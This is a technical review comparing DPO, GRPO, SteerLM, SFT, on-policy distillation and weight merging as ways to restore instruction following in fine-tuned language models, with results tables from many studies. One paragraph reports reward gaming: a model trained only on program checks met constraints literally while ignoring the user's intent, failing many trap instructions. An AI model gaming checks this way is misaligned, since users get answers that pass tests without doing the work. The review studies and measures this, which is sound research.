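Eight rounds of DPO left the model's IFEval score unchanged, while GRPO raised it by 11 points. Of the benchmark's 541 prompts, the GRPO model passed 60 more than the original, and the offline DPO model passed six fewer.

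Guo and colleagues blame the shortage of usable instructions. Rejection sampling needs at least one answer that passes, and DPO needs one that passes and one that fails. For about 60% of the instructions, all 64 answers failed. This cannot be the whole explanation, because GRPO also learns nothing when every answer in a group fails. But GRPO samples again after each update, so an instruction that is too hard at first can become useful later. Iterative DPO had only eight chances to benefit from this. The DPO settings also came from earlier work, and the paper describes no search for better ones. Online DPO closely matched GRPO in experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, so infrequent sampling or poor settings are more likely causes than the DPO loss itself.

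In the GRPO run, a judge model also checked that each answer did what the user wanted. Without this added check, the IFEval score reached 90.0%, but the model more often met the stated constraints without doing what the user wanted. Guo and colleagues measured this with trap instructions, such as a request for a blog title in double angle brackets, which a model can technically satisfy by returning only the word "title" in brackets. In a run that used only program checks, the model failed as many as 66% of the traps. With the added check, the score on FollowBench, where GPT-4o judges open-ended constraints, rose 4 points, much less than on IFEval.

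Pyatkin and colleagues also compared DPO and GRPO on the same prompts, this time with DPO pairs from five other models. In each pair, the chosen answer met every constraint in the prompt and the rejected answer broke at least one. They started from two versions of Tülu 3 8B, one trained only with SFT and the other also trained with DPO on general preferences.

| Starting model | Test | Before | After DPO | After GRPO |
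|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 after SFT | IFEval | 72.8 | 76.9 | 85.8 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | IFBench | 20.7 | 25.2 | 28.6 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT and DPO | IFEval | 81.1 | 79.7 | 89.7 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT and DPO | IFBench | 25.5 | 29.3 | 30.6 |

GRPO scored highest in every comparison, and a second round of DPO lowered the IFEval score slightly. But GRPO's lead was smaller on IFBench, whose constraints were not in the training data. In the last row it led by 1.3 points, or about four of the 300 prompts. Much of its lead on IFEval may therefore come from training on the types of constraint that IFEval tests.

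The DPO pairs were also skewed towards easy prompts. The best of the five models, Qwen-72B, met all the constraints on only 26% of the prompts. Of the answers that met every constraint, 54% were to prompts with a single constraint and 2% to prompts with five. A model trained with GRPO could still receive partial rewards on the hard prompts.

Rewarding only constraint satisfaction had cut the second model's AlpacaEval win rate from 33.5% to 21.3%. Pyatkin and colleagues reduced that loss by adding a reward model. An answer that received some reward from the constraint checks gained an extra point if the reward model scored it above 7, and lost half a point otherwise. The resulting model kept nearly half of the IFEval gain and most of its chat quality, scoring 86.1 on IFEval and 31.6% on AlpacaEval. Its IFBench score was 30, compared with 44.6 for the version trained on constraints alone.

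### When the model rarely produces the right answer

Reinforcement learning loses its advantage if the starting model almost never samples the wanted behaviour. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) tested such a case by training models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters to answer from a supplied text even when it contradicted what they had learned earlier. The starting models seldom did so on the training prompts. GRPO brought small gains, SFT moderate ones and DPO the largest, with a near-perfect score on questions like those in training. DPO's training pairs already contained the wanted answer, whereas GRPO could reinforce it only once the model produced it.

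The study also ranked attention heads, the units that make up a model's attention mechanism, by their influence on the task. Seven of the top eight heads before training were still in the top eight after DPO. This suggests that DPO made the model use a mechanism it already had, much as a repair would if further fine-tuning had only suppressed instruction following.

DPO also did slightly better than GRPO in *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trained a model to write plans for an agent. The agent succeeded on 21% of tasks with DPO and 18% with GRPO. According to the paper, this is because the planner only has to rank alternative plans for the same instruction, which is what preference pairs teach.

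A badly damaged model is more like the context-grounding case than like Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which already scored 73% on IFEval before GRPO. The damaged model may first need DPO on pairs whose compliant answers come from another source, and then reinforcement learning. The Tülu results give this order some support, since GRPO reached a higher score when it started from the DPO-trained model.

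## Do the results hold after other kinds of fine-tuning?

There is too little evidence to say whether DPO's lead on image models carries over to models trained on domain text, new languages or long reasoning. Studies of a chip-design model, a Basque model, an Arabic model and several reasoning models do not compare RLHF, DPO and SteerLM. In the chip-design, Basque and Arabic studies, the model had not yet learned to follow instructions, so training taught the skill rather than restored it. The closest example of restoring it is a study of reasoning models, in which GRPO raised IFEval scores by 7 to 17 points.

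### Domain text: chip design

In *ChipNeMo*, Liu, Ene and colleagues (2023) adapted Llama 2 to the work of NVIDIA's chip designers. They continued its pretraining on 24 billion tokens, mostly internal source code, documentation and bug reports. The same kind of training damaged the alignment of Llama 2-Chat, which had already been through RLHF, so badly that they called the resulting model useless for later tasks. They report no scores for that model and no attempt to repair it.

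Instead, they trained the base model on the chip text and then taught it to follow instructions. This order adds little compute, since the chip text took 20,500 GPU-hours for the 70-billion-parameter model and SFT took 840. But it requires the base model and a full set of instruction data. A developer who has only a damaged chat model may not have these.

Liu and colleagues compared SFT with SteerLM for the instruction stage. SFT used 128,000 general examples, while SteerLM used 56,000 Open Assistant examples scored by a predictor. They trained each version with and without another 1,400 examples written by chip experts. Human raters then used a 1-to-7 scale to grade answers to questions about internal designs and tools. In some runs, the model also received passages retrieved from company documents.

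| Model (70B) | Expert examples | Rating without documents | Rating with documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat | no | 1.81 | 3.86 |
| Llama 2, SteerLM | no | 1.99 | 3.46 |
| ChipNeMo, SFT | no | 4.68 | 5.06 |
| ChipNeMo, SteerLM | no | 5.12 | 5.68 |
| ChipNeMo, SFT | yes | 4.89 | 5.06 |
| ChipNeMo, SteerLM | yes | 4.80 | 5.26 |

The paper's main reported gain for SteerLM, 0.62 points, is the difference between 5.68 and 5.06. With the expert examples included, SteerLM leads by only 0.20 points with documents and trails by 0.09 without documents. Liu and colleagues think the expert examples did not fit SteerLM's scoring system well. The predictor had not been trained on chip-design answers, and it scored the experts' answers slightly lower for quality, helpfulness and correctness. A model trained on those scores could learn to avoid the experts' way of answering when asked for top scores.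 Anyone using SteerLM on a specialist model should therefore first check the predictor on good answers from that domain.

The ratings are also a poor measure of instruction following. Llama 2 and ChipNeMo had the same SteerLM training in the second and fourth rows, but ChipNeMo scored 3.1 points higher without documents, so the raters mostly rewarded knowledge of the company's chips. SFT and SteerLM also used different general data, so even the differences between them may not come from the quality scores.

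Neither SFT nor SteerLM was consistently better on other tasks. On 146 easy scripting tasks for a Python tool, the SFT model succeeded within five attempts on 61% and the SteerLM model on 49%. On 708 easy tasks for a second tool, SteerLM led 45% to 27%. For a set of 30 bug reports, raters scored SteerLM higher on technical summaries (5.05 against 4.50) but SFT higher on suggestions about assigning the work (5.45 against 4.27). All these models had been trained on the expert examples.

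In the pretraining experiments, a higher learning rate did much more damage. At the main runs' rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, the 7-billion-parameter model's MMLU score barely changed, from 45.7% to 44.6%. At a rate 60 times higher, it fell to 26.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The score on chip-design questions also fell, to 25.5%, although the model had just been trained on chip text. These are multiple-choice tests, so a change in answering style is unlikely to explain the drop. The model had probably lost knowledge that a small set of preference labels cannot restore.

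Low-rank adapters did not easily solve the problem because they limited how much the model learned. On the 13-billion-parameter model, they raised the chip-design score from 47.1% to at most 49.6%, while full training raised it to 57.7%. Adapters also limited learning when Shi and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts.

### New languages: Basque

In *Pipeline Analysis for Developing Instruct LLMs in Low-Resource Languages*, Corral, Sarasua and Saralegi (2024) also began with a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and continued its pretraining on 80% Basque and 20% English text. Its average score on Basque language tests rose from 48.8 to 61.2, and its English average fell by about 2 points.

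They then trained the model to follow instructions on 518,000 examples machine-translated from English into Basque. For DPO, they translated UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, which gave them 61,135 pairs. They also applied DPO with the same pairs to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had none of the earlier Basque training. A native speaker graded each model's answers to 100 Basque prompts.

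| Starting model | Training in Basque | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | instructions | 14% | 34% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | text, instructions | 23% | 41% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | text, instructions, DPO | 30% | 37% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | none | 6% | 26% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | DPO | 2% | 25% | 73% |

DPO seems to have helped only the model that was already proficient in Basque, but with 100 prompts, neither model's change is certain. If we treat the grades before and after DPO as independent, the 7-point gain has a standard error of about 6 points. Corral and colleagues also did not train a model by SFT on the chosen answers alone, so some of the gain could come from extra training in Basque rather than from the preferences.

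They conclude that preference training works much better on a model adapted to the language. But one starting model had been through both Basque pretraining and Basque instruction training, and the other had been through neither, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two. Running DPO on the model in the first row, which had only the instruction training, would have shown which one mattered.

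Llama 3.1 8B Instruct could still follow instructions in English, where it answered 91 of 100 prompts correctly. It struggled with Basque, and DPO is a weak way to teach a language because its loss rewards a wider gap between two answers rather than fluent writing. When a model fails in a new language, developers should therefore test it on the same prompts in a language it knows well. If it does well there, it probably needs more text and instructions in the new language before any preference training.

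Translated preference data may also lack good examples of exact compliance, because an English answer that contains a required keyword or stays just under a word limit may no longer do so once translated into Basque. The graders rated whether an answer completed the task accurately, so the study cannot show whether the model improved on such constraints.

### New languages: Arabic

*Jais 2* (2026) describes how its developers trained two Arabic-centred models from scratch, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. For DPO, they collected more than 200,000 preference pairs on general conversation, Arabic, mathematics and instruction following. To expand the data, they had the model answer rewritten prompts, then asked a leading language model to criticise each answer and supply a better one.

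The developers report that DPO improved instruction following in both English and Arabic, but their account of that stage gives no before-and-after scores. The training recipe also included GRPO, so the finished models' results do not show the effect of DPO alone.

Before DPO, the models had trained on large sets of narrow tasks, including 624,000 examples of identifying Arabic dialects and 540,000 of summarising text. This training could have weakened instruction following, although the data also included general instructions. Some of the gain from DPO could therefore have come from restoring what was lost. To find out, the developers would have needed to test the models before the narrow-task training, after it and again after DPO.

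### How much do reasoning models lose?

A reasoning model writes a long chain of reasoning before its answer. Developers usually train one with SFT on a stronger model's reasoning, with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, or with both.

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 reasoning models on 420 mathematics prompts. Each prompt adds one to three constraints that a program can check, such as answering in Chinese or using exactly three bullet points. The best model, Qwen3-14B, met every constraint on only 50.7% of the prompts.

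To test whether training itself lowers instruction-following scores, Fu and colleagues also trained four Qwen2.5 base models themselves. For SFT, they used 18,000 correct solutions from QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a reward for correct answers. Instruction following fell the most in the general 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | All constraints met | Mathematics accuracy |
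|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| SFT | 7.9% | 23.1% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 7.6% | 32.8% |
| GRPO | 10.5% | 28.4% |
| GRPO with a small format reward | 14.5% | 24.8% |

SFT halved the model's compliance. GRPO alone did less damage, and adding a reward of 0.1 for using the markers that separate reasoning from the answer seems to have prevented most of it. The other three models started at about 10% compliance and lost at most about 2 points, which is within the sampling error for 420 prompts. None of the four had been taught to follow instructions, so they had little compliance to lose, and the experiment probably understates the loss for an intact chat model.

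Part of the problem comes from reasoning itself, not from changes to the weights. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) compared 14 models with and without a prompt to reason first, and 13 scored lower on IFEval when they reasoned. Fu and colleagues suggest that long reasoning puts too much text between the instruction and the answer. To test this, they repeated the constraint at the end of the reasoning. Qwen3-32B then met all the constraints on 59.3% of prompts instead of 43.8%, but its mathematics accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. A small model trained on a larger model's answers gained 4.5 points in compliance and lost 9.3 in accuracy.

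These gains required no training, so the models could already meet some of the constraints they had been ignoring. This suggests that fine-tuning had suppressed the ability rather than erased it. Repeating the constraint is also easy to try before retraining the model to restore instruction following, provided the developer checks that the answers are still correct.

Reasoning models also often ignore instructions about the reasoning itself. *ReasonIF* (2025) gave six open models the same instructions, applied either to the reasoning or to the final answer, and all six complied less often in the reasoning. It did not test versions of the models from before reasoning training, so it does not show whether that training caused the difference.

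### Reinforcement learning on reasoning models

Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Instructions are all you need*, used GRPO to improve instruction following in four reasoning models and four ordinary chat models. They used GPT-4o to add up to five constraints to each of about 3,000 instructions, then split every instruction into a series that starts with one constraint and adds another at each step. The easier versions give a model some reward even if it almost never meets all five constraints at once.

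The reward is the average score over the constraints in the prompt. A program checks constraints such as JSON output. For constraints such as writing for a six-year-old, a small classifier estimates the probability that the answer complies. Training the classifier needs no human labels, because an answer written after a constraint was added serves as a positive example for that constraint, and the answer written just before serves as a negative one.

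The accuracy of these labels depends on how well the model writing the answers follows instructions. A damaged model might ignore the new constraint, and then both answers would fail and the positive label would be wrong. Ren and colleagues built the classifiers for their Qwen models from Qwen2.5 chat models, even when the model in training was a reasoning model. A developer repairing a damaged model could similarly use the original model both to write the answers and as the base for the classifier.

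The table gives prompt-level IFEval scores under the loose scoring rule. The first four models are reasoning models.

| Model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 42.3 | 58.8 | 16.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.7 | 71.7 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 74.9 | 83.7 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.7 | 87.1 | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 43.6 | 65.2 | 21.6 |
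| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.9 | 78.9 | 5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 73.8 | 83.0 | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 82.4 | 85.0 | 2.6 |

The reasoning models gained 10.7 points on average and the chat models gained 9.6, so the method seems to improve compliance in general. The results give no sign that it works especially well when an ability has been suppressed. We also cannot calculate what share of a loss it restored. The distilled 7B model scores 12.2 points below Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but DeepSeek built it from a mathematics model in the same family, so that gap does not measure damage from reasoning training.

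Ren and colleagues also trained the distilled 7B model on the same instructions in several other ways. In self-rewarding training, the model grades its own answers. ProxyReward grades them using questions and answers that a strong model wrote in advance.

| Training of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | IFEval | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7 | 41.7 |
| SFT on QwQ-32B's answers | 62.7 | 39.2 |
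| Self-rewarding | 65.1 | 44.1 |
| GRPO, Bradley-Terry reward model | 65.6 | 39.4 |
| ProxyReward | 68.4 | 45.4 |
| GRPO, classifier and programs | 71.7 | 49.1 |
| GRPO, QwQ-32B judging each constraint | 72.5 | 51.1 |

SFT used the same prompts as the main GRPO run but gained only 1 point on IFEval and lost 2.5 on FollowBench, so the prompts alone do not explain GRPO's improvement. The teacher, QwQ-32B, scores 83.9 on IFEval, so a weak teacher does not explain SFT's poor results. However, there is no mention in the description of the SFT run of filtering out answers that broke a constraint, which would have made SFT a stronger baseline.

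The kind of reward mattered as much as the choice of reinforcement learning. With a Bradley-Terry reward model, as in ordinary RLHF, GRPO gained 3.9 points on IFEval and lost 2.3 on FollowBench. Scoring each constraint separately worked much better. The large judge gave the best results but took 25 seconds to grade what the classifier graded in 0.2 seconds. None of the runs is labelled DPO or SteerLM, so the study doesn't show how either would have done.

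In one example, the prompt asked for a poem about a curious cat, with a title in double angle brackets, fewer than 13 sentences and no commas. The model planned for all three constraints in its reasoning, but then wrote 15 sentences with many commas and no title. After training, it met all three. On two benchmarks, GPT-4.1 also judged the trained model's answers to be more consistent with its reasoning. Because the model had understood the constraints before training but had not acted on them, its ability to follow instructions again seems to have been suppressed rather than erased.

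To protect the models' reasoning, Ren and colleagues mixed in 4,501 mathematics problems and 1,929 science questions and rewarded correct answers. The models mostly kept their general abilities, though scores fell on some benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B also dropped from 7.6 to 7.1 on WritingBench, a test of writing quality, while its IFEval score rose by 7.4 points. Yoon and colleagues saw a similar trade-off.

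## Can training on the model's own answers restore the ability without preference labels?

Training on the model's own answers can often restore at least part of the ability, if the developer still has the original model. The damaged model writes answers to ordinary prompts, the original model scores every token, and training moves the damaged model towards the original. Experiments on models fine-tuned on company documents, role-play and medical questions recovered between about a third and four fifths of the lost IFEval score. None of these experiments ran RLHF, DPO or SteerLM on the same damaged model, so it is unclear whether preference labels would have worked better.

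### Why it matters who writes the answers

Two studies compared how much a model forgets when it learns a new task by SFT and by reinforcement learning. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. Reinforcement learning used GRPO with a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty. Because a badly chosen learning rate can exaggerate how much any method causes a model to forget, the study trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs. As the new skill improved, scores on six benchmarks of earlier abilities, including IFEval, hardly changed with GRPO but fell with SFT, most steeply after training on mathematics.

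In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The new task was following checkable instructions, answering MMLU questions, or solving Countdown puzzles, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For SFT, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote the answers, and the researchers kept only the correct ones. The table gives changes in percentage points for the two larger models. "Other tasks" averages the remaining tasks, competition mathematics and two safety tests.

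| Model | New task | SFT: new task | SFT: other tasks | GRPO: new task | GRPO: other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | instructions | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | instructions | +24.2 | −5.6 | +17.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | +9.4 | −14.6 | +8.4 | −0.2 |
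| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | +10.4 | −29.2 | +29.2 | +0.3 |

SFT also reduced chat ability. Llama's AlpacaEval win rate was 41.6% at the start, 0.0% after SFT on Countdown and 42.0% after GRPO on the same puzzles. Even SFT on instruction following lowered the win rate to 23.5%, so a developer who tries to repair a model by training it on a stronger model's compliant answers could raise its IFEval score but make it a worse assistant.

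The answers in these SFT runs were correct, so wrong content cannot explain the forgetting. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) offers an explanation based on a simple mathematical model of classification. SFT fits the style of a correct demonstration as well as its content, and fitting the style can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers on older tasks. A reward for correctness doesn't depend on style, so it doesn't push the model toward the demonstration's style. The analysis covers only single-token answers, but it agrees with the replay experiments of Shi and colleagues, where the model's own answers were safer than the dataset's.

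### Testing the alternative explanations

GRPO trains on the model's own answers and, unlike SFT, also lowers the probability of wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues used four training objectives to separate the effects of these two features on the chemistry questions.

| Objective | Who writes the answers | Trains against wrong answers | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | the model in training | yes | low |
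| 1–0 Reinforce | the model in training | no | low |
| SimPO | others | yes | high |
| SFT | others | no | high |

1–0 Reinforce samples answers from the current model and runs SFT on the correct ones, so it amounts to rejection sampling with new samples at every update. It caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. SimPO caused about as much forgetting as SFT, even though it trained the model against wrong answers.

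Chen, Razin and colleagues ruled out two other features of GRPO as the reason it causes less forgetting than SFT. Removing its KL penalty made little difference, except when they trained Llama models on instructions. Using a version of REINFORCE without GRPO's advantage estimate gave smaller gains than GRPO on most tasks but still caused much less forgetting than SFT.

They also tested how recently the model must have generated the answers. Sampling once from the starting model and keeping the correct answers did not reliably cause less forgetting than using the larger model's answers. Across the two smaller models and three tasks, it caused less forgetting in three cases and more in the other three. Sampling new answers at the start of each pass through the data worked much better. SFT on those answers matched or beat ordinary SFT on the new task, with little or no forgetting.

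### How far KL divergence explains it

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to how much training changes the model's outputs. They measured this as KL(π₀‖π) on prompts from the new task, where π₀ is the model before training and π is the model after it. In a small image-classification experiment, this KL divergence predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96, whichever training method they used, compared with at most 0.58 for measures of weight change. For the language models, the R² for KL divergence was 0.71.

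Reinforcement learning moves the model less than SFT on an outside author's answers because it reweights answers that the model already gives. Suppose a model gives two correct answers with probabilities 0.4 and 0.1, and wrong answers the rest of the time. Keeping only correct samples raises these probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2. The result has a KL divergence of 0.69 from the starting model, the smallest of any distribution over correct answers. If the outside author always writes the less likely answer, SFT reaches the same accuracy at a divergence of 2.3.

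If distance determines forgetting, SFT on suitable answers should cause no more forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the image experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the labels that gave perfect accuracy with the least divergence, and SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on data from a model trained with reinforcement learning also matched that model's trade-off.

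Chen, Razin and colleagues, however, found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting, and SFT on the larger model's answers sometimes moved a model further but harmed it less. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) reports a small experiment in which SFT and on-policy distillation shifted the model's output by almost the same amount on a different measure of distance. The model retained 83% of its earlier performance after SFT and 95% after on-policy distillation.

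*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) provides the strongest counter-evidence. It compared distillation on the student's own answers with distillation on other answers. The learning rate had the largest effect on forgetting, and at equal rates the student's own answers led to slightly more forgetting in nearly every comparison. With KL divergence in the direction that SFT uses, a low rate avoided most of the forgetting and still taught the task. In *Retaining by Doing*, however, SFT at a low rate did not reach the same performance on the new task. The learning rate may therefore explain part of the advantage of on-policy data, and a comparison of repair methods is convincing only if the rate was tuned separately for each method.

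### What this suggests about RLHF, DPO and SteerLM

Neither *RL's Razor* nor *Retaining by Doing* tested DPO, SteerLM or PPO with a learned reward model. The table gives the likely behavior of each, inferred from the closest method the papers did test.

| Repair method | Who writes the training answers | Closest tested method | Likely loss of the new skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | the model, at every update | GRPO | small |
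| Online or iterative DPO | the model, repeatedly | SFT on fresh answers each pass | small |
| Offline DPO, self-sampled | the model, once | SFT on answers sampled once | moderate |
| Offline DPO, borrowed pairs | others | SimPO | larger |
| SteerLM | mostly others | SFT | larger |

The inference is weakest for offline DPO, which, unlike SimPO, has a reference model and usually runs at a low learning rate. In the LLaVA comparison, DPO on pairs sampled once kept most of the model's visual skill. SteerLM did harm in the same comparison even though LLaVA had written the answers itself, so training on the model's own answers doesn't always prevent harm.

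*RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing* also study how to prevent a loss rather than repair one. A repair starts from the damaged model, and the ability at risk is the domain skill. A method that changes the model as little as possible protects that skill, but it also favours the smallest change in behaviour that earns the reward. For a terse model, that could be a terse answer that just meets the constraint.

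KL penalties have a similar limit. According to *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026), a penalty computed on the current task's prompts prevents forgetting only if those prompts are close enough to the old data. Mixing in domain examples, as OpenAI mixed pretraining text into InstructGPT's training, protects the skill more directly. In the mathematical model of *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), SFT on new data alone eventually reduces the old behaviour's probability to zero, while mixing in a fraction λ of old examples preserves it with weight λ.

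### How on-policy distillation works

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In ordinary distillation, the teacher writes the answers. In on-policy distillation the student writes them, and the teacher only computes how probable it finds each token. For a repair, the student is the damaged model π and the teacher is the original model π₀. The reward for token y_t is

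log π₀(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π(y_t | x, y_<t).

Suppose a prompt asks for three bullet points, and the damaged model has written one. It assigns a probability of 0.8 to ending the answer and 0.05 to starting another bullet, while the original model assigns 0.02 and 0.6. The reward is log(0.02/0.8), or −3.7, for ending the answer and log(0.6/0.05), or +2.5, for starting another bullet. Training therefore makes the damaged model less likely to end the answer at this point and more likely to start another bullet.

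The average of this reward over the student's answers is −KL(π‖π₀). This is the RLHF objective without the reward model and with the original model as the reference. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* notes that implementing it takes a one-line change to code for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

The method needs prompts and the original model's log-probabilities, but no ratings, preference pairs or reward model. It is also efficient, because a 300-token answer gets 300 scores instead of the one a reward model would give. Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on mathematics by reinforcement learning, then distilled the result back into the starting model. Distillation reached the same level with a seventh to a tenth as many updates as reinforcement learning.

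Training on the original model's answers can at best reproduce that model's behaviour on the prompts used, so training on its answers to domain prompts would remove the new skill.

### The company-documents experiment

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, tested this kind of repair in October 2025. It wanted an assistant that knew the company's internal documents and still followed instructions. It started with Qwen3-8B, which was already trained to follow instructions. Training on the documents alone taught the model the most about them but nearly halved its IFEval score.

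| Model | Questions about the documents | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (original) | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, after on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

Qwen3-8B generated the chat data by answering prompts from Tulu 3, a broad public collection. Training on its own answers preserved its chat ability better than training on answers from the larger Qwen3-32B. However, no mixture of documents and chat data kept its IFEval score at 85%. With low-rank adapters, the model learned less from the documents and still lost some instruction following.

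The repair used Tulu 3 prompts, with Qwen3-8B as the teacher. It recovered 4 of the 6 points that the mixed-data model had lost. Knowledge of the documents also rose by 5 points, although the prompts were unrelated to the documents. Apparently, the model already had the new knowledge but could not recall it as easily in its damaged state.

The chat data accounts for most of the protection in the table, the difference between 45% and 79%. The post gives no result for distilling the 45% model, so the experiment does not show that the method can repair severe damage. The 4-point gain is also small for a test of 541 prompts. It is about 1.7 times the standard error if these are prompt-level scores and we treat them as independent. Thinking Machines Lab did not run a preference method for comparison.

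In a test of plain SFT on a model's own answers, Qwen3-32B answered the Tulu 3 prompts and then trained on those answers. Its IFEval score fell at every practical learning rate, although in theory the training should have changed nothing. The suggested reason is that each batch is a small sample whose proportions differ slightly from the model's true probabilities. The first updates therefore shift the model a little, and the saved answers no longer match its current probabilities. On-policy distillation avoids this drift because the student keeps writing new answers and the teacher stays fixed.

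### Repairs of role-play, medical and judge-trained models

Chen, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation*, provide a larger test. They repaired a Qwen3-4B model they had trained on role-play, and II-Medical-8B, a public model built from Qwen3-8B with SFT and reinforcement learning. Each repair used two teachers. The original model scored answers to 10,000 general prompts, and a frozen copy of the damaged model scored answers to 10,000 domain prompts, which protected the new skill.

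In the table, the domain scores are averages over four role-play measures and two medical tests.

| Model | Role-play: IFEval | Role-play: domain | Medical: IFEval | Medical: domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 30.9 | 84.7 | 48.1 |
| Damaged | 67.7 | 41.1 | 49.0 | 54.5 |
| SFT on both teachers' answers | 76.0 | 40.3 | 48.6 | 53.8 |
| On-policy distillation | 79.7 | 42.9 | 48.1 | 54.8 |
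| Improved version (CaMOPD) | 80.4 | 45.0 | 59.9 | 54.7 |

On the role-play model, ordinary on-policy distillation recovered 77% of the lost IFEval score, and SFT on the teachers' answers recovered 54%. Neither method recovered anything on the medical model. CaMOPD recovered 82% of the lost score on the role-play model and 31% on the medical model. All the distilled models kept their domain skill.

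CaMOPD alternates between the two teachers' signals, taking three recovery steps and then one preservation step. Averaging the signals in one batch cancelled part of both, because updates that restored general behaviour mostly opposed updates that preserved the domain skill. CaMOPD also concentrates on the answers where student and teacher differ most, because the many answers with small differences dilute the useful corrections.

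It is unclear why the medical model was so much harder to repair, since the general prompts came from the same collection. It had lost more than twice as many points, through longer training that included reinforcement learning, so part of the ability may have been erased. Answer quality also recovered less than compliance did. In judged comparisons of creative writing, the role-play model's score had fallen from 65.8 to 4.2, and CaMOPD raised it only to 33.3.

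Distillation can also repair damage from reward training. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model that improved at knowledge, code and reasoning when a judge supplied the reward, but lost some useful conventions in its answers. Its developers distilled it from the checkpoint before that stage and recovered 81% of the loss across six benchmarks. The 29,988 prompts were mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with no text extraction, translation or code, yet scores on extracting answers from a text recovered by 74% to 99%. According to the report, distillation shifts all of a model's behaviour, including parts that needed no repair.

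### Conditions for success

A higher-scoring teacher does not always produce a better student. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a small reasoning model, R1-Distill-1.5B, on mathematics with two teachers. One was the same model after further reinforcement learning, and the student closed more than 80% of the gap to it. The other, the larger R1-Distill-7B, scored slightly higher than the first teacher but did not improve the student.

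From this and similar runs, they conclude that the teacher should reason similarly to the student and have something new to teach. Similarity shows in how much the two models' most likely tokens overlap. This overlap rose from about 72% to 91% in successful runs and stagnated in failed ones. In a repair, the original model should usually meet both conditions as the teacher, since the damaged model was fine-tuned from it and has lost an ability that the original still has.

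In the same study, Li, Zuo and colleagues used distillation to train the model after further reinforcement learning, with its own earlier checkpoint as the teacher. On mathematics prompts, the student returned almost exactly to its earlier level. This is encouraging for a developer who wants old behaviour back, but it confirms that using the original model as the teacher on domain prompts can erase the gains from further training.

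If the student and teacher have diverged too much, a round of SFT on the teacher's answers can bring them closer before distillation starts. This helped in experiments by Li, Zuo and colleagues, where the student was a base model. It may also help a badly damaged model, though SFT tends to cause forgetting.

Long answers weaken the signal, because the teacher has to judge text that it would never have written. When the teacher took over after 1,000 tokens of the student's reasoning, it raised accuracy by 37 percentage points, but when it took over after 16,000 tokens, it raised accuracy by only 2 points. Training worked best with answers of up to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens and became unstable at 10,000 or more. Answers to most everyday instructions are much shorter, but a reasoning model's answers may exceed these limits.

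*Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) distilled R1-Distill-1.5B from two teachers on instruction-following prompts and concluded that a lower distillation loss does not by itself ensure better instruction following. A developer therefore has to run IFEval or a similar test during training to tell whether the ability is recovering.

### Merging the weights instead

A developer with both models can also combine their weights without any training. The simplest version is a weighted average,

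θ_merged = (1 − α) · θ_damaged + α · θ_original,

where α is the original model's share. If the fine-tuning used a low-rank adapter, this is the same as shrinking the adapter. *Model Merging Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Bioacoustic Foundation Models* (2025) used it to restore instruction following in NatureLM-audio, a model for animal sounds built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following* (2026) applies the same idea to a clinical model.

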